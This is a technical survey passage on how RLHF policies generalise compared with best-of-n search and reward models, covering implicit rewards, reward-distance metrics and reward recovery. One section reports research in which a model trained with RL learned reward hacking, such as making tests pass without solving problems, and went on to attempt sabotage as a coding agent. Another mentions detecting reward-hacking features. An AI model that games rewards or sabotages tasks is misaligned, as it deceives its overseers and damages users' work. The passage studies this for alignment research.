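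The average excess gap can also be positive when most prompts have no excess. If ten of the 200 contract prompts had an excess gap of 10 points and the rest had none, the average would be 0.5. The developer should therefore count how many contract prompts have a gap above the median for familiar prompts. By chance, about 100 of the 200 would be above it, give or take 20, so a count of 130 would suggest a problem with contracts in general.

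Extra answers per prompt can't make up for too few prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives an upper bound on the sampling error in a policy's average result from $m$ prompts with $K$ answers each. The bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}+1/\sqrt{mK}$. For 1,000 answers in total, it is about twice as large with 100 prompts and ten answers each as with 1,000 prompts and one answer each. Long prompts favour more answers per prompt, because the model has to process each prompt only once, however many answers it generates. If processing a prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating an answer, $K=4$ gives the lowest bound for a fixed amount of compute. Search still has to draw $n$ answers for every prompt.

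### An early direct comparison

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested how well an RLHF policy generalises compared with best-of-n sampling. Starting from LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, they compared a supervised fine-tuned model, an RLHF policy trained from it with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model.

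The models for the first task, summarisation, were trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons, then tested on other Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The second task, following instructions, used models that the AlpacaFarm project had already trained and released. The familiar test prompts came from the same generation process as AlpacaFarm's training prompts. The two new sets were AlpacaEval, which collected prompts from other open datasets, and "sequential instructions", which ask for several related steps at once, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

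GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference, which was a human-written summary in the first task and an answer from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in the second. The table ranks the three systems by how often they beat the reference.

| Test prompts | Kind | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | Familiar | Best-of-16 | RLHF | Supervised |
| News articles | New | Best-of-16 | RLHF | Supervised |
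| AlpacaFarm | Familiar | RLHF | Best-of-16 | Supervised |
| AlpacaEval | New | RLHF | Best-of-16 | Supervised |
| Sequential instructions | New | RLHF | Best-of-16 | Supervised |

Within each task, the policy and search ranked the same on familiar and new prompts. Search beat the policy on news articles, but also on the familiar Reddit posts. In the instruction task, the policy stayed ahead of best-of-16 even on sequential instructions, the hardest shift, so RLHF policies do not always fall behind search on unfamiliar prompts. The policy also held up much better on sequential instructions than the supervised model did.

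Kirk and colleagues didn't investigate why the ranking differed between the tasks, but they note that the tasks are very different and the training procedures weren't identical. They used a single $n$ and didn't match the policy and search by KL divergence, so a larger $n$ might have changed the result for instruction following.

All three systems did worse on news than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts. The reward model predicted human choices with 75.8% accuracy on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries. Annotators also agreed with each other less often on news, about 66% of the time compared with 70% on Reddit, so the reward model may not have become worse. Kirk and colleagues infer that best-of-16 did worse on news because the supervised model generated worse candidates. If the reward model had also deteriorated, best-of-16's performance should have dropped more than the supervised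 model's, but both dropped by the same amount.

The study doesn't establish how large the reward gap was, because it reports scores from the training reward model only as PPO training curves. Search's win on news could therefore mean that the policy missed answers the reward model would have scored highly, or that the policy scored higher than best-of-16 but had over-optimised. Scoring the test answers with the existing reward model would distinguish these explanations with little effort.

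The use of GPT-4 as the judge is another weak point. Kirk and colleagues checked GPT-4 against people on 25 prompts per test set in the summarisation task. On news, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF policy's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the supervised model's 8% of the time. People preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. With so few articles, this disagreement could be chance, but it casts doubt on whether RLHF beat supervised training on news. The human check didn't include best-of-16.

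A second set of experiments used OPT, an older family of open models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The models were trained on one kind of Reddit post (short posts, negative posts or posts from a relationship forum) and tested on the rest. Kirk and colleagues split the human comparisons the same way, so the new prompts were unfamiliar to both the policy and the reward model. A separate reward model, trained on all the data, scored the outputs. The RLHF policy beat best-of-64 search at medium sizes, but search did better in models above 2.7 billion parameters, on both familiar and new posts.

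Part of the trend with size may come from the reward models. In a smaller check, their accuracy was 48%, 50% and 54% at the three smallest sizes, compared with 50% for guessing. Search can't help much with a reward model that weak. The judge was also a reward model trained on the same kind of human comparisons, so it may have shared some of the training reward models' errors.

Kirk and colleagues also measured how varied the answers were. With the largest OPT model, a measure of differences in meaning between answers to the same prompt was 0.45 for the supervised model and 0.06 for the RLHF policy. Search among such similar answers would show a small reward gap even if they were poor. RLHF also made answers to different prompts more alike. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but stayed about as varied across prompts as the supervised model on most measures, so RL training must have contributed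 to the loss. A policy that uses one style across prompts could do badly on a task that needs another, although the study didn't test this. Raising the KL penalty made the answers even less varied.

These models are now several years old. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-16 and PPO with a newer model, Tulu 3 8B. But they didn't divide their test tasks into familiar and new ones, so their experiment doesn't repeat Kirk and colleagues' comparison.

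### When the answers are unfamiliar to the reward model

Kirk and colleagues measured reward model accuracy on stored pairs of summaries, not on their own policy's answers. A reward model can do well on stored pairs but badly on a policy's answers. *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) showed this by keeping the kind of prompt fixed and changing where the answers came from.

In one study, researchers trained ten policies and ten reward models of increasing quality from LLaMA2-7B, using questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites, and ran RLHF with every pairing. Improving the policies and reward models beyond a certain quality no longer improved the results of RLHF. Neither seemed to have trouble with the RL prompts. The policy answered them almost as well as it answered prompts like those in its own training, and the reward model could still distinguish good existing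 answers from worse ones.

Lu and colleagues then had two of the policies answer 1,000 of the RL prompts. People and the best reward model each chose the better answer in every pair. The reward model disagreed with people about 40% of the time in the detailed results (35% in the abstract), compared with 50% for random guessing. Larger models didn't help. Agreement was 60.5% with 7 billion parameters and 60.4% with 70 billion.

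Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because people disagree with each other. If two annotators agree 70% of the time, as in the Reddit summary data, and every pair is equally hard, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would disagree with a single annotator about 18% of the time. The answers also came from the best and fifth-best of ten policies, so many pairs may have been close in quality.

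Lu and colleagues call this a discrepancy between the reward model and the policy, but they measured the reward model's disagreement with people about the policy's answers. That doesn't show that the policy would have fallen short of what search could find. The policies also hadn't yet gone through RL, so the reward model's errors were present before any optimisation could exploit them.

To find troublesome prompts without human labels, Lu and colleagues propose a metric called SEAM. For a prompt $x$ with a known good answer $y$, they collect worse answers $y_i$ and measure how far the reward model wrongly prefers each one:

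$$\epsilon_i=\max\{0,\;r(x,y_i)-r(x,y)\}$$

SEAM adds up these errors, weighting each by how likely the policy is to write $y_i$. The worse answers can come from GPT-4, from similar questions, or from an algorithm that edits text to make the reward model score it incorrectly.

Removing the 20% of RL prompts with the worst SEAM values improved RLHF performance by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. GPT-4's answers worked best. The algorithm's edits reliably led the reward model to give wrong scores, but the policy would almost never write the resulting text.

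Taken literally, the practical version of the formula reverses the intended weighting. To avoid penalising long answers, it replaces each probability with a log-probability per token, which is negative, and the lowest totals count as the worst. A one-point error then contributes −2 if the policy is fairly likely to write the answer and −9 if it is very unlikely to, so errors on unlikely answers count more. The filter did improve training, but that doesn't confirm the explanation behind it.

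### When a reward model suits search but not training

*RewardBench 2* tests reward models mostly on human prompts that earlier benchmarks hadn't used. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. New prompts explain at most part of that drop, because the tasks were also harder and random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

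Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how useful the model is. For search, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning and had 113 reward models choose among them on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the reward models' choices.

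The PPO runs started from the same supervised model and used 17 reward models. The supervised model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version if the reward models matched the policy's training setup.

Results dropped sharply when the reward model had started from a different model than the policy, such as a Llama Instruct model in place of a Tulu model. They also dropped sharply when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts. The drop was larger with mismatched starting models, and it persisted when Malik and colleagues changed the KL penalty. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy.

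A reward model can therefore work well for choosing among a model's answers but poorly for training that model. One possible reason is that best-of-16 scores only answers that the supervised model wrote, while PPO moves the policy towards answers that may not be in the reward model's training data. Flat rewards, which slowed training in Razin and colleagues' experiments, could also be responsible. *RewardBench 2* doesn't settle which explanation is right.

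These results compare search and training by test scores, so they don't measure the reward gap directly. In the second case, the prompts were unfamiliar to the reward model during training, rather than to the policy after release. The results still suggest a problem for the four-step design. If search with some highly rated reward model beats the policy on new prompts, the policy may have trained against an unsuitable reward model, and the gap might have been just as large on familiar prompts.

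### What the generalisation bounds cover

Two theoretical papers from 2026 set limits on how much RLHF can lose outside its training sample. Tang and colleagues limit the difference between a policy's measured result under the reward model and its true result, when both include the KL penalty. Besides sampling noise and an error from cutting off extreme values in the KL estimate, their limit includes a term for errors in the reward model:

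$$\text{reward error}\;\le\; C_{\text{prompt}}\;C_{\text{policy}}\;\sqrt{L}$$

$L$ is the reward model's average squared error on its own training distribution, for scores between 0 and 1. $C_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how far the prompts have shifted from those in the human comparisons. $C_{\text{policy}}$ measures how far the policy's answers have shifted from those that annotators compared.

Suppose contracts made up 1% of the prompts in the comparisons but make up 20% in deployment, and the other prompts keep their relative frequencies. Then

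$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{0.01}+\frac{0.8^2}{0.99}}\approx 2.2$$

If contracts made up only 0.1% of the comparisons, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ would be 6.4. If the comparisons included no contracts, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ would be infinite and the bound would give no guarantee. The theory assumes this case doesn't occur, but it matters most for an entirely new kind of prompt.

The bound is also loose. For the ideal policy in the earlier three-answer example, $C_{\text{policy}}$ is about 2.4. If every prompt were like that one and the reward model's typical error were 0.1, then in the 1% case the bound would allow an average error of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

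The same argument applies to best-of-n, because the argument depends only on which answers reach the user. Best-of-n makes an answer at most $n$ times as likely as it is under the model being sampled. If annotators compared answers from that same model, the best-of-n version of $C_{\text{policy}}$ can't exceed $\sqrt{n}$ (4 for best-of-16), whereas a trained policy has no such fixed limit.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on something closer to the gap between the policy and search. It bounds how far the trained policy falls below the best possible policy on the KL-penalised objective, averaged over prompts. By the identity given earlier, this difference is the policy's average shortfall. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ training prompts, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times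 as many prompts roughly halve it.

This result assumes that training uses the true reward rather than a reward model's scores, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer. The mathematics would also apply to a reward model's scores if they had that form. More importantly, the average is over the same distribution the training prompts came from. If those prompts were about cookery, the theory covers unseen cookery questions but not questions about contracts.

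Li and colleagues also assume that training prompts cover the relevant features increasingly well as the number of prompts grows. They prove that, in an ideal case where the prompts cover every feature, enough data recovers the true weights exactly. The policy would then be optimal on every prompt, including new kinds, because the same weights apply to all of them. Real networks, however, learn their own features, and a new task may depend on features that training never used.

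The limit is weaker for a policy that training hasn't fully optimised. With stochastic gradient ascent, which updates the policy using a sample of prompts at each step, the optimisation part shrinks only as $T^{-1/8}$ after $T$ steps, so halving it takes 256 times as many steps.

### Retraining and reweighting the reward model

Developers can collect new human comparisons on the current policy's answers, but this is slow and expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reuses the old comparisons instead. When a reward model can't match people's preferences everywhere, ordinary training favours accuracy on answers that the supervised model often gives. Those answers become less relevant as RL changes the policy, and the paper shows that the resulting error can remain even with unlimited data.

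Their method gives more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to write. For a comparison between a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\;\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If RL has made the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, the comparison counts five times as much as before. The developer retrains the reward model with these weights, continues RL for a while, then repeats the process.

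The weights can become extreme. If both answers are now 1,000 times as likely, their comparison gets a weight of one million, and a single annotator's mistake could dominate training. Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces this risk but introduces some bias. A power of 0.5, for example, reduces a weight of one million to 1,000. In tests on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm chat, the method outperformed standard PPO, DPO and the earlier Reward Learning on Policy, which retrains the reward model on the current policy's answers without new human labels.

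None of this corrects for new kinds of prompt. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the distribution of prompts stays the same, so prompt probabilities cancel out of the weight. A developer could add a factor for prompts that have become more common, but if the comparisons include no contracts, there is nothing to reweight and someone has to collect judgements on contracts.

A better reward model doesn't by itself improve the policy on contracts. The developer also has to add contract prompts to RL training, or use search when a user asks for a contract. If the existing reward model already ranks contracts well, RL training needs only the new prompts, not new human judgements. A policy that scored well under the old reward model may also show a large gap under the retrained one, so a report of a reward gap has to specify which version produced the scores.

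### From chat to agent tasks

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a larger shift than any in Kirk and colleagues' study. *Reward hacking* means earning reward through an unintended shortcut, such as making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. The researchers gave a pre-trained model information about such shortcuts, then trained it with RL on coding tasks where the shortcuts worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage when working as a coding agent.

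After RLHF with ordinary chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but continued to misbehave in agent tasks. Using a wider variety of prompts in RLHF was one of the remedies that worked.

The headline results are rates of misbehaviour, without reward-model scores for the agents' actions or a comparison with search, so they don't establish that the policy failed to transfer what RLHF taught it in chat, though it looks that way. It did fail to transfer if the reward model would have given the sabotage a low score and scored some of the policy's other attempts higher. If the reward model would have scored the sabotage highly, search would have failed too.

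The success of more varied prompts favours the first explanation, because RLHF could hardly have removed the misbehaviour if its reward signal didn't score it lower. But the misbehaviour came from earlier training on different rewards, so RLHF had to remove an existing habit, and a KL penalty would have pulled the policy back towards a model that already had it. The case is therefore weaker evidence about policies that start without such habits. To test the first explanation directly, researchers could run many attempts at each agent task, score the complete records with the RLHF reward model, and have people check whether the highest-scoring attempts were honest.

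## The reward implied by the policy's own probabilities

A search can show that the policy missed a good answer only if the search finds one. The policy's probabilities for answers allow a second comparison with the reward model, and this one works for any answer, including one an expert wrote. RL training makes some answers more likely and others less likely than they were under the reference model. A researcher can use those changes to calculate the *implicit reward*, the reward function that would make the policy's shift away from the reference model optimal.

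### From probabilities to a reward

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The implicit reward of a trained policy $\pi$ has the same form:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

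Here $c(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the prompt. The policy's probabilities contain no information about it, because $Z(x)$ absorbs any constant added to the scores of every answer to a prompt. Like the reward model's scores, implicit rewards can therefore be compared only between answers to the same prompt, where $c(x)$ cancels:

$$\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right]$$

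Suppose people prefer one of two answers, and training changes the log-probabilities as follows. The last column uses $\beta=0.1$ and sets $c(x)$ to zero.

| | Before training | After training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −60 | −55 | +5 | 0.5 |
| Rejected answer | −50 | −49 | +1 | 0.1 |

The policy is still about 400 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one, so its raw probabilities rank the pair wrongly. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, by 0.4 points, because training raised the preferred answer's probability by a larger factor.

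The size of the difference also shows how much of the reward model's preference the policy has learned. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.2 points higher, the policy has learned only a third of that preference. The ideal policy would have shifted the log-odds by 12 instead of 4, making the preferred answer about seven times as likely as the rejected one.

This measure is closely related to the shortfall. Let $D(x,y)=r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y)$ be the disagreement between the reward model and the implicit reward on one answer. With $c(x)=0$, the resampling weight $w$ is exactly $e^{D/\beta}$, so the shortfall becomes

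$$\text{shortfall}(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{D/\beta}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[D]\;\approx\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(D)}{2\beta}$$

The approximation holds when the disagreements are small compared with $\beta$. The shortfall is a single number for each prompt, while $D$ shows which answers cause it.

To calculate $D$, an engineer needs the probabilities that both models give to each answer. Small changes add up in long answers. If training lowers the log-probability of each token by 0.01 for reasons unrelated to the reward, the log-probability of a 600-token answer falls by 6, or 0.6 points at $\beta=0.1$, which is more than the difference in the example.

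### Ranking answers by raw probability

Users receive samples from the policy, so a researcher might care more about its raw probabilities than about how far training moved them. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports *ranking accuracy*, the share of human-labelled pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the open models tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

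They also calculated an idealised ranking accuracy, which a model would reach if training met its objective perfectly. If a proportion $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, the ideal policy has

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table gives results on AlpacaFarm's validation pairs, in percent. The idealised figures depend on $\beta$, so each is a median over a range of $\beta$ values. The per-token columns use log-probabilities divided by the answer's length.

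| Model | Training | Whole answer | Idealised | Per token | Idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | DPO | 42 | 99 | 54 | 98 |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | DPO | 42 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | RLHF | 40 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma 7B IT | RLHF | 40 | 93 | 54 | 73 |

Length may explain some of the whole-answer scores below 50%, because people often prefer longer answers and every extra token lowers an answer's probability. Dividing by length brings the models only slightly above chance.

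Like DPO models, the two RLHF models fell short of their idealised accuracy, but this doesn't show that they departed from their own reward models. Idealised accuracy is based on human raters' preferences, so the gap combines the policy's shortfall with any errors in the reward model. The test pairs may also differ from the answers the policies sampled during RL training.

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation only for DPO. They trained three models on Anthropic's comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the run they describe in most detail, with Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when validation loss was lowest. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is $c$ higher than for the preferred one, DPO corrects the ranking only when its loss on the pair falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta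 c)$ or below.

In the worked example, $c$ is 10 and the loss starts at 0.69. Training reduces it to 0.51, but the ranking doesn't change until the loss reaches 0.31. If $c$ were 50, the loss would have to fall below 0.007. DPO can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening the margin on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

Ranking accuracy is also an unreliable guide to the quality of the policy's own answers. Early in DPO training, a Pythia 2.8B model's ranking accuracy rose along with its win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Once the parameters had moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though test loss was still improving. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pre-training.

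The implicit reward has a similar weakness. If training lowered the log-probability of the preferred answer in the example from −60 to −62 and that of the rejected one from −50 to −58, the implicit reward would be 0.6 points higher for the preferred answer, a larger gap than before. But both answers would have become less likely, so the policy must be writing something else more often, and the pair doesn't show what.

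### Implicit and explicit reward models on shifted data

DPO fits the implicit reward to human comparisons using the same Bradley–Terry formula as an ordinary reward model. A DPO policy can therefore act as a reward model, and researchers can compare it with an explicit one trained on the same data.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit and explicit reward models using three open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one of three preference datasets, then tested on that dataset and five others. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were evenly matched, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. They reported that the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

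They also used a 2-billion-parameter model to test new prompts and new answers separately. For new prompts, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries, the same shift that Kirk and colleagues used. For new answers, they kept the prompts the same, had Llama 3 models write the answers, and had GPT-4 compare them. The implicit reward model was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests.

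The difference affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to label new answers for two more rounds of DPO, with a different set of prompts from the reward models' training prompts. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced the weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on wording. An explicit reward model instead calculates its score from a hidden representation, the network's internal summary of the prompt and answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training on one also changes the scores of the others.

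The implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, and the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position must sum to one. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, the alternatives, including "Certainly", become less likely in total. Rewarding one wording can therefore lower the implicit reward of another with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues derived this effect for a network whose hidden representations stay fixed during training, then tested it on networks without that restriction.

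In a simple test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer four responses expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. Both learned this perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models scored 100% and the implicit models about 2%, far worse than guessing.

The larger experiments used six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

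| Training comparisons | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Familiar | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Familiar | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

After chat training, the implicit models outperformed the explicit ones on mathematics and code, so they aren't worse on every kind of unfamiliar material. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Lin and colleagues' test datasets leaned towards chat and summarisation, so their shifts may have involved more rewording than change of subject. The two experiments' results also differ on familiar chat data, where Lin and colleagues found almost no difference between the two kinds of model.

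Razin and colleagues rejected another explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as judge them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit models judged new routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit models' 98.0%, but produced no correct routes.

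They also proved that training can make the implicit reward score every correct answer $\delta$ points above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For a one-point margin at $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy might still write one only once in 45 million. The implicit reward can therefore rank every pair the same way as the reward model while the policy almost never writes the better answer.

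This result doesn't refute the explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, which concerns the quality of the answers that policies write. Razin and colleagues accept that a difference in difficulty between judging answers and writing them may contribute to that quality.

Both sets of experiments used models trained directly on comparisons. The explicit reward model wasn't used to train the DPO policy it was compared with, so their disagreement doesn't show that a policy failed to follow its reward model. In RLHF, tokens still compete for probability, so rewarding one phrasing could make another less likely. But the policy may sample several phrasings of the same answer during training, and the reward model can then reward each of them. Neither paper measured which effect is stronger.

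### Distances between reward functions

Accuracy on pairs ignores the size of the differences in score. A distance between reward functions uses all the scores, but it has to ignore differences that don't affect which policy is best. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

For single answers to prompts, EPIC has two steps. The first subtracts each prompt's average score, which removes $c(x)$. The second calculates the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of adjusted scores, which ignores their scale:

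$$d_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the adjusted scores differ only by a positive factor, and 1 if one set is the negative of the other.

The table applies this to the earlier three-answer example, with reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, scores 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta=0.5$. It sets the first answer's implicit reward to zero and gives all three answers equal weight in the EPIC distance.

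| Policy | Probabilities | Implicit rewards | EPIC distance | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal policy | 0.13, 0.35, 0.52 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly undertrained | 0.40, 0.39, 0.21 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Missed the best answer | 0.30, 0.65, 0.05 | 0, 0.90, 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

The evenly undertrained policy learned the right preferences, but its implied reward differences are half as large as the reward model's. EPIC can't detect this because it removes differences in scale, which don't affect the best policy when there is no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, scale does matter, because doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Researchers comparing an RLHF policy with its reward model therefore need to report the scale as well as the EPIC distance.

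Training made the third policy less likely to write the dull answer but no more likely to write the excellent one. Its EPIC distance is 0.51 when every answer counts equally, but 0.30 when answers are weighted by the reference model's probabilities, because the excellent answer then gets only 5% of the weight. A researcher looking for answers that training missed should include plenty of answers found by search or written by experts.

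EPIC's full definition also covers tasks with many steps. In these tasks, a developer can add rewards that cancel over the whole task, such as a point for opening a file and a matching deduction for closing it, without changing the best policy. EPIC removes such additions by averaging over a chosen mixture of situations and actions, which may include impossible transitions from one situation to another.

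STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a later family of distances that accounts for how the environment responds to actions. Each one converts both reward functions to a standard form, rescales them to the same size, and measures how far apart they are. STARC distances give upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward function when the other is the true one. For single answers, a STARC distance that uses ordinary Euclidean length is exactly twice the EPIC distance, so the choice between them matters mainly for agent tasks.

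### Recovering a reward from an RL-trained model

Researchers have also tried to recover the reward from a model's internal activity. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained small models with PPO to continue film reviews positively. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from very negative to very positive, so the correct score for every word was known. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Training Objectives* (2023), used "implicit reward model" to mean the changes that RLHF makes inside a language model, not the log-ratio of probabilities.

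They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the five layers whose parameters had changed most during training. This network represents a layer's activity as a small number of active features, which are easier to interpret. They compared sentences that differed in one word, such as "great", "okay" and "awful", and used the distance between the activity for "great" and for "okay" to estimate how strongly the model had learned to favour "great". Finally, they fitted a linear function, called a probe, to predict these estimates from the features, and compared its predictions with the VADER ratings.

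The probe's scores agreed only weakly with the VADER ratings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.093 for Pythia-160m, 0.042 for Pythia-70m and 0.023 for GPT-Neo-125m. Only the Pythia-160m result was statistically significant. A tau of 0.093 means that the two rankings order about 55% of word pairs the same way. In one mismatch, the probe gave "precious" a score of −0.81, while its VADER rating was 2.7.

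The probes got the sign right for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones. On models trained with DPO, where a probe only had to separate rewarded from unrewarded text, accuracy was at least 99.8%. However, a language model can usually distinguish praise from criticism before any RLHF, and the reported baseline was a probe with random weights rather than a probe of the original model, so high accuracy on this easier task doesn't show that RLHF taught the distinction.

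The probes were more accurate for words that the trained model wrote often, which is directly relevant to unfamiliar material. Marks and colleagues suggest that the models may not have learned the finer differences between rarer words. The difference in accuracy could also come from the probes, which had to estimate a detailed reward from five layers using unbalanced data.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain a policy, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy given a reward. It works from behaviour alone, so it is useful to an outside auditor who can collect a model's answers but can't see its probabilities.

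In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied this to Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which they had trained with PPO to avoid toxic language. They fitted a linear reward function that scored non-toxic outputs from the trained model above toxic outputs from the original one. This function classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

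Those figures measure agreement with toxicity labels, not with the original reward model. Sorting the outputs by toxicity also supplied much of the answer in advance, so the accuracy is weak evidence about what the policies had learned. The method found many different rewards. Eight of the fitted functions for the smaller model classified sentences about equally well, but some mostly penalised toxic text while others mostly rewarded harmless text.

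*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison. It trained Llama-2-7B against each of five known reward models, then tried to reconstruct each reward model from the outputs. For every prompt, a network received one answer from the trained policy and four from the starting model, and learned to identify the trained policy's answer. With enough data, the optimal score for each answer is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for the prompt. This is the implicit reward divided by $\beta$, so the method recovers the ranking of answers to a prompt but not the reward's original scale.

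The reconstructed scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known reward models and agreed with them on 84–88% of pairs. The average Pearson correlation was 0.885, which corresponds to an EPIC distance of about 0.24 if the prompt averages had been removed first. About 91% of the answers in one reward's top tenth were also in the other's.

Beigi and colleagues then used the reconstructed rewards to train new policies from the starting model. On average, the new policies' gain in the original reward was 94% of that achieved by the policies they were meant to reproduce, and GPT-4 preferred their answers 48% of the time. The probabilities matched less closely. KL divergence from the original trained policy was 0.046 for the starting model and 0.024 for the new policy, so about half the difference remained. Evidently, two policies can earn similar rewards while assigning quite different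 probabilities to answers.

They also broke the reconstructed reward down into features and looked for ones that were unusually active in examples of reward hacking. In a policy that had learned to write overlong answers, they found features for repetition, padding and unnecessary caveats. In another test, penalising such features reduced the difference between the training reward and a more trusted one from 1.86 to 0.41. The method requires roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so it is less useful for problems that nobody has noticed.

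Of this group, these results come closest to testing whether an RL-trained policy absorbed its reward model, but the main experiments didn't include unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Where both models' probabilities are available, calculating the log-ratio directly would be more informative on such prompts than using a reconstruction network. The network has to generalise to them itself, and its errors could be mistaken for the policy's.

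### Whether a poorly trained policy has a reward to recover

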